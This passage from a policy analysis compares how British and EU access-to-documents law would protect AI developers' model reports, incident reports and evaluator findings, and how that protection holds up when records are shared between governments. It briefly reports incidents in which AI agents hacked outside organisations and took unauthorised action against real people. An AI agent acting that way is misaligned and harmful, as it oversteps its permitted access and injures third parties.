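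The Court of Justice held in *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020) that an agency may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality for some kinds of documents but does not have to. A company that opposes a release must explain how disclosing particular passages would harm it, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. PTC had not done this when the agency asked for its views.

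A developer that calls its entire model report a trade secret could therefore lose protection for the few pages that need it, as it could in the United States. AI developers have one advantage over PTC, because parts of a model report could help attackers, and the public-security exception is not subject to the public-interest test.

PTC lost, but a judge had suspended the release during the case, so the report stayed secret for more than four years after the agency's decision. Most AI test results would be worthless to a competitor by then, so a developer could get nearly everything it wanted from a lawsuit it eventually lost. This is a serious weakness in the system from the public's point of view.

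### When the AI Office investigates

Investigation documents are harder for the public to obtain. The Court has let the Commission presume that releasing its files on competition and state-aid cases would do harm, partly because special rules already limit who may see those files. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) creates similar rules for cases that could lead to fines under the AI Act, so the Commission has a good argument for applying the presumption to those cases too.

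Under those rules, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision setting a release date at least a week away, which gives the company time to go to court.

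A competitor's lawyers may also see a developer's documents. If the Commission accuses a company of breaking the Act, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full case file, including documents from other companies, but they may not show confidential material to their client. A company that volunteers documents for such a case automatically agrees to this access.

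Keeping the data on the developer's own servers protects it less reliably in the EU. The Commission can demand access to model weights and source code, and require a developer to switch off logs of what the testers did. The developer might then not know which dangerous answers the testers saved.

### Two items under both systems

| Item | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| (d) Incident report | Section 41 for the developer's account; sections 31 and 38 for an unfixed flaw | Commercial interests and investigations, unless the public interest overrides them; public security for an unfixed flaw |
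| (f) The evaluator's own report on the model | Section 43 for commercially harmful findings; section 24 for working attacks | The same exceptions as for item (d) |

Suppose the incident in item (d) is a theft of model weights. In Britain, the developer would probably report it to the institute voluntarily and in confidence. Officials could withhold details of the flaw that the thief used until the developer fixed it. They would find it harder to justify hiding the theft itself, especially if the stolen model put people at risk. Embarrassment alone would not justify secrecy, though the developer could argue that it would lose customers if its reputation suffered.

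In the EU, signatories to the code have to report the theft. According to BCLP, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the AI Office opened a formal case, the public would probably have to wait for most of the report. Even without a formal case, the Commission could argue that releasing the report would interfere with its inquiries.

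The Commission is already collecting records of this kind. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, so the companies may have to send sensitive material before anyone settles that question.

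Item (f) is better protected in Britain and the EU than in the United States, where Exemption 4 may not cover findings that CAISI made itself. Section 43 and the EU's commercial-interests exception both apply to a government's own findings if release would harm the developer. But under both, the requester can argue that the public interest outweighs that harm. If an evaluator found that a model on sale helps people build weapons and that its safeguards do not stop them, the public interest would be a strong argument for releasing that conclusion, but not the prompts that produced it.

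Britain's AI Security Institute also publishes some of this information without a request, including a report on an incident in which AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An evaluator that has described its own failure in public will struggle to argue that the basic facts of a developer's incident must always stay secret.

### Sharing with several governments

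A refusal by one government does not bind the others. An American journalist who gets nothing from CAISI can send the same request to the British government, and a colleague in Paris can try the EU institutions. If one government releases the data, the others may be unable to keep it secret. For example, if CAISI withheld an incident report and the Cabinet Office later published most of it, CAISI would struggle to argue that the developer still keeps those passages private.

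A developer should assume that each passage is only as safe as its least protected copy. It can send every government the same main document, but the dangerous annexes only to those that need them. Inconsistent redactions are a particular risk. If Britain released the test scores but withheld the questions, and the EU did the reverse, a reader could combine the two versions to recover both.

Governments also share information with one another. Britain's institute has partnerships with its American and Australian counterparts. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes the American partnership. The Australian agreement covers sharing information on AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The British institute and CAISI have jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese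 model, so they probably hold some of the same records.

Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if those regulators have agreed to protect it adequately. In Britain, section 27 can protect information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, but officials must weigh the public interest. American courts have treated foreign governments as "persons" under Exemption 4, so a British test result sent to CAISI might be better protected in America than one CAISI produced itself.

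The notice clause in each agreement should also cover copies received from another government, so that the developer has time to tell the other governments what is about to become public.

The US government may also limit what a developer can share abroad. ITPro reported that the government asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. A developer should find out about any such restriction before it promises documents to London or Brussels. If US officials classify part of a test result, the developer may have to send Europe a version without that part, and readers could infer from the gap that the tests found something serious.
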